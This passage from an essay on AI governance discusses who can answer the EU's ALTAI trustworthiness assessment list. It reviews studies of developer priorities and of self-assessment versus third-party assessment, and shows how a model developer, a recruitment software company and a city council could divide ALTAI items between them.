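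### Information that only the developer has

A developer who can't predict how a model will be used still knows things about the model that nobody else does. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 publications with evidence about how documentation works in practice. They point out that some facts can't be deduced from a finished system, such as how people labelled the training data or which ethical reviews took place. Because these facts may be very hard to reconstruct later, Winecoff and Bogen recommend recording them during development.

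The people who labelled the recruitment tool's training data may have treated a career break as a bad sign. The council can discover by testing that the tool marks down such breaks, but not why. If the model developer kept the labelling instructions, the recruitment company may be able to fix the cause.

Puhlfürß and colleagues take a similar view of model developers, although their 43 requirements leave out accessibility. They see a model card as a way for model developers and the people who build on their models to exchange this kind of information. They suggest that developers may in practice treat the cards as marketing, which would help explain why so few of the 43 requirements appear in them.

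Some of the people who would use this information have asked for it. The EU-funded SHAPES project tested technology for people over 60, and Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, applied ALTAI to three of its seven pilot themes:

- a smart mirror for people with cognitive decline, with a fall sensor and exercise programmes;
- a rehabilitation tool that follows a person's exercises through a video camera;
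- phones and wearable devices that monitor the health of people with chronic diseases when they travel.

The leader of each pilot completed the web tool. The study's researchers then held a separate workshop with each pilot's researchers, developers and healthcare providers.

The pilots' overall results were best for transparency and worst for technical robustness and safety. The tool produced 43 recommendations on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, far more than on any other requirement, and 17 of them went to at least two pilots. They included making the data representative, teaching developers about bias, and consulting affected communities about the definition of fairness. A team that uses somebody else's model can't do much about the data behind it, so some participants wanted to know how well publicly available models and datasets met ALTAI's requirements before building them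 into their products.

Participants found the list itself easy to use, but its recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply. All three pilots were advised to enter competitions for AI that reduces environmental harm, which has little relevance to a team working on rehabilitation exercises. Participants also struggled to interpret their scores. Two of the three pilots received no recommendations on technical robustness and safety, although it was the area with the worst result.

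One leader answered for each pilot, so the trial can't show how often developers of health technology have these problems. The other four themes dropped out because they lacked ethical approval or didn't complete every phase, so the three that remained were probably better organised than average.

A model developer's records have limits. Winecoff and Bogen note that a component may behave differently once it becomes part of a larger system, so the system developer has to test it again. Companies may also refuse to share their records. In AI-PROGNOSIS, a European project on Parkinson's disease, people worried about intellectual property, reputation and liability resisted proposals to disclose source code, the origin of data and details of how models behave. A confidential agreement between two companies can overcome some of this resistance, but it doesn't help a hospital that downloads a free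 model.

### Is it a question of priorities?

AI-PROGNOSIS also produced the best-known figures on what developers consider important in ALTAI. The project develops models that estimate a person's risk of Parkinson's disease, its progression and their response to medication. In *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (2026), Saad, Dias and colleagues surveyed ten of the project's AI developers and data scientists, who worked at two academic centres and three smaller companies.

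Each person rated the importance of ALTAI's 19 subsections to the project as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). The researchers averaged the ratings for each subsection and multiplied each average by 10/3, so a subsection that everyone rated low would score 3.3.

| Subject | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | First in the top band, which runs from 8.4 to 7.1 |
| Accessibility and universal design | First in the third band, which runs from 5.8 to 5.0 |
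| Impact on work and skills | 4.8 |
| Impact on society at large or democracy | 4.7 |
| Environmental well-being | 0 |

Saad and colleagues link the low scores for work and society to earlier research, in which technical teams often saw such effects as vague, hard to act on or outside their responsibility. They argue that the project's managers and ethics bodies must still make sure somebody deals with these effects.

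The researchers counted the answer "unrelated" as zero but left zeros out of the averages. If eight people had called a subject unrelated and the other two had rated it high, it would have scored a perfect 10. The scores for work and society could therefore hide the fact that several people thought the subject had nothing to do with the project. The zero for the environment means that the respondents considered it unrelated, not that they rated it very low.

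The survey also sampled only ten people, all technical staff on the same project, and eight of them were men. If all ten rated a subject, one person changing their rating from low to high would raise its score by 0.67, more than the gap between work and the bottom of accessibility's band. The survey didn't include patients, carers or doctors, who might have cared more about accessibility. Saad and colleagues describe it as an internal exercise and don't claim it represents other developers.

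Surprisingly for a medical project, stakeholder participation scored higher than general safety and traceability, which were in the same band as accessibility. The results therefore don't divide simply into technical and social subjects either.

More fundamentally, the survey measured how important the items were to developers, not whether they could answer them. A developer may care about democracy but not know how to assess a Parkinson's model's effect on it. Environmental impact is a better example of a topic that developers could have addressed but set aside, since the project monitored its use of computing resources and considered the energy used in training.

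Other gaps in AI-PROGNOSIS came from limits on data collection, not from the team's priorities. Data protection law and ethics reviews prohibited or discouraged collecting data on race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, so the team couldn't fully check whether its models worked equally well for different groups.

Developers' priorities also depend on their employers. Winecoff and Bogen found that obstacles to good documentation include a lack of time and incentives, poor communication between teams, and paperwork that doesn't fit into people's daily work. A developer whose manager rewards only accuracy will probably prioritize accuracy over documentation. The SHAPES partners also found it hard to persuade suppliers to act on ALTAI's findings when no law required it. Much of the list does remain unanswered for reasons other than difficulty, but these obstacles make it a bit unfair to blame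 developers' attitudes.

### Should developers assess themselves?

Radclyffe and colleagues think self-assessment is part of the problem. They argue that people shouldn't assess their own work, and that an independent assessor can suggest improvements a team wouldn't think of. They expect AI to need auditors and rating schemes, much as companies have independent auditors for their accounts. The SHAPES partners also thought an outside assessor could help.

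The trials give another reason for this. Whoever decides that an item is not applicable often saves themselves work. Nobody outside the Human Brain Project survey checked whether the 26 people who left it really had no significant AI. An assessor might also have asked Borg and colleagues about the electricity used for overnight training.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment for outsiders to carry out. The assessor first makes a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, then interviews people ranging from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects. The assessor then compares the work with a description of good practice and writes a report with recommendations. The researchers tried the assessment on a company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for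 allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the assessment. They found early signs that it is usable and can identify problems specific to a system, but they ran both trials themselves and say it needs larger and longer studies.

A third party here means anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this could include a colleague from another department, who would be less involved in the work but have the same employer.

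Self-assessment is simple and cheap, as Radclyffe and colleagues concede, and a team can do it in the first month of a project, when the design is still easy to change. Outside assessors may not get access to important data, as Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge, and few people have training in this kind of work. Assessors also can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. If the model developer didn't keep its labelling instructions, neither an auditor nor the council can consult them. The developer therefore has to keep records in either case, and the remaining question is whether somebody else should check them.

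A facilitator is a cheaper compromise. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022) draw on assessments they led for several teams, including developers of facial recognition and of software that analyses the mood of social media posts. They propose keeping ALTAI as the core of the process and adding an analysis of who could be affected, a map of how data move through the system, and a table of risks with measures to address them.

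They added the table because advice such as "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system" doesn't tell a team what to do. In their facial recognition example, one risk is that operators will rely too much on the machine. They rate its likelihood as 4 out of 5 and its impact as 3, and propose courses for operators and guidance on how accurate the system is in particular situations. This is much more useful than the tool's recommendation. But their evidence that the additions help is their own experience as facilitators, and they don't compare teams that used the additions with teams that used ALTAI alone.

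### Should every organisation get the same list?

Radclyffe and colleagues complain that ALTAI ignores an organisation's size, its maturity (how far it has got with AI) and the system's risk. This complaint applies to the questions as well as the scores. They would expect nearly perfect results from a big technology company whose whole business depends on AI, but not from an equally large firm trying out its first dataset. The SHAPES partners also objected that ALTAI ignores risk.

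Risk is a more convincing reason than size or maturity to vary how much scrutiny a tool gets. A tool that suggests the order of songs in a playlist needs less scrutiny than one that decides who gets an interview. Size is a weaker reason because an unfairly rejected applicant loses the interview whether the software company has five employees or 50,000. A small company might reasonably write shorter answers, but its tool shouldn't be allowed to discriminate more. Maturity matters while an experiment uses only old data and affects nobody, but once the tool ranks real applicants, the company's inexperience is a reason to be more careful.

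Radclyffe and colleagues would also let organisations compare themselves with their peers, as they can with credit ratings or car safety tests. A manager who learns that competitors do much better has a reason to act quickly. But if hardly any recruitment software works with a screen reader, an inaccessible tool will look average. Comparison also requires companies to answer the same items, whereas ALTAI lets each company choose which to answer.

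Borg and colleagues propose separate versions of ALTAI for the concept, development and operation of a system, because many of the questions seem to assume a finished product. A researcher could then answer "not yet" instead of "not applicable". A postponed question may be forgotten, so the answer should state when the team will return to it and who is responsible. For projects that design products together with users, Rajamäki and colleagues similarly suggest checking ALTAI's recommendations after each step and treating some of them as design principles from the start.

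Borg and colleagues also want versions of ALTAI for different sectors, just as the general safety standard IEC 61508 has led to specialised standards, including one for cars. Groups of ethicists and engineers could begin by adding examples from medicine, finance or the car industry. Stahl and Leach would also collect examples of good practice, so that teams could see how others had handled a question.

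Sector versions would make the questions clearer, but they wouldn't settle who should answer them. The braking system's supplier and the carmaker are in the same sector but need different questions. The responsibility table that Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues use comes closer to solving this problem, because each party gets its own interview.

### Dividing the items for the recruitment tool

ALTAI doesn't assign its items to particular companies, but a buyer and its suppliers can do so themselves. Suppose that one firm trains a model to extract skills from CVs, the recruitment company builds the ranking tool around it, and the city council uses the tool. They might divide ten items like this:

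| Item | Who answers | What the others supply |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (sample question on rights) | Deployer | Model developer: known biases. System developer: tests of the ranking |
| Representative data | Model developer, for the training data | System developer: a description of the expected applicants |
| Accuracy | System developer | Model developer: how often the model misses or invents a skill |
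| Definition of fairness | System developer | Deployer: whether the definition suits its vacancies and legal duties |
| Team's contact with users and subjects | Each developer, for its own team | Deployer: recruiters and applicants willing to take part |
| Accessibility | System developer | Model developer: errors on CVs with unusual layouts. Deployer: barriers that people report |
| Stop button or procedure | System developer for the button, deployer for the procedure | Model developer: warning of known faults |
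| Impact on work | Deployer | System developer: which of the recruiters' tasks the tool takes over |
| Redress | Deployer | System developer: a way to find and reassess affected applications |
| Environmental impact | Model developer, for training | System developer and deployer: how much they use the model |

Only two of the ten items are mainly the model developer's responsibility, and it shares a third, the one about the team. But it has to supply information for most of the others, so a developer that can't answer an item may still have something to contribute to it.

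The model developer's error rates are a good example. Suppose the model recognises 95% of the skills in CVs by native speakers and 80% of those in CVs by people writing in a second language. If a job requires one skill, the gap between qualified applicants in the two groups is 15 percentage points. If it requires three skills and the errors are independent, the tool will recognise all three for 86% of qualified native speakers (0.95³) and 51% of qualified second-language writers (0.8³), so the same model produces a gap of 35 points.

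The model developer can't calculate this effect, because it doesn't know how many skills each vacancy requires. The recruitment company can calculate it only if it receives separate error rates for the two groups.

The model developer should pass on the error rates, along with where its training CVs came from, how people labelled them, whom it consulted, and which uses it didn't test. It should also tell the recruitment company before it changes the model, since an update can make the company's own tests out of date.

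The recruitment company then has to turn this into information the council can use. Recruiters need to know that the tool is less reliable for people writing in a second language, but they don't need to know the model's architecture. The council also needs the company's definition of fairness, the results of its tests with disabled recruiters and applicants, and instructions for stopping the ranking and finding applications the tool may have ranked wrongly.

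The council also has to report problems back to the recruitment company, because only the council will hear from applicants who complain, and only its recruiters will notice that good candidates keep appearing near the bottom of the list. The company can then check whether the fault is in its ranking or in the model, and tell the model developer if it is in the model.

Each party should also pass on the items it left unanswered and explain why. Otherwise, the model developer might leave accessibility to the recruitment company, the company might leave it to the council, and the council might assume that its supplier had already dealt with it. Borg and colleagues avoid this by naming the carmaker as responsible for accessibility instead of writing only "not applicable", which would leave the carmaker to guess.

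### When the model could be used for anything

The division changes if the recruitment company builds its tool on a general-purpose model. The model's developer may not know that anyone is using the model to read CVs, and can't study every product its customers might build.

Some of the developer's answers stay the same because they don't depend on the recruitment tool. It can still report how much electricity training used, where the data came from, and whether its team consulted users or people the model could affect.

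The developer can answer other items only conditionally. It can't assess the rights of the council's applicants, but recruitment is an obvious use for a model that processes text, so it could test the model on pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break or the applicant's sex. It could publish the results with a warning that a different prompt or ranking method may change them. If it hasn't run this test, it can say so. It can report accuracy separately for different tasks instead of as one figure. For accessibility, it can test whether the model correctly interprets writing by people with dyslexia, but not whether a blind recruiter can use a ranking screen that another company designed.

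The questions about jobs, stopping the system and redress are almost entirely for the recruitment company and the council to answer. The model developer can offer a broad forecast about office work and a way to report faults, but it can't promise that someone at the council will reread an application.

This leaves the recruitment company to test the model on CVs itself, and to repeat the tests whenever the model developer releases a new version. A company with eight developers may find this difficult, so the model developer has a reason to test the most common and most dangerous uses once, instead of leaving hundreds of customers to test them separately.

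Which items a developer can answer also depends on how it supplies the model. A firm that sells access over the internet can ask its customers what they use the model for, so after a few months it will know many of the uses it couldn't predict. It can then add tests for those uses and update its answers. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has far less chance of finding out, and depends on users to report what they have built and what went wrong.
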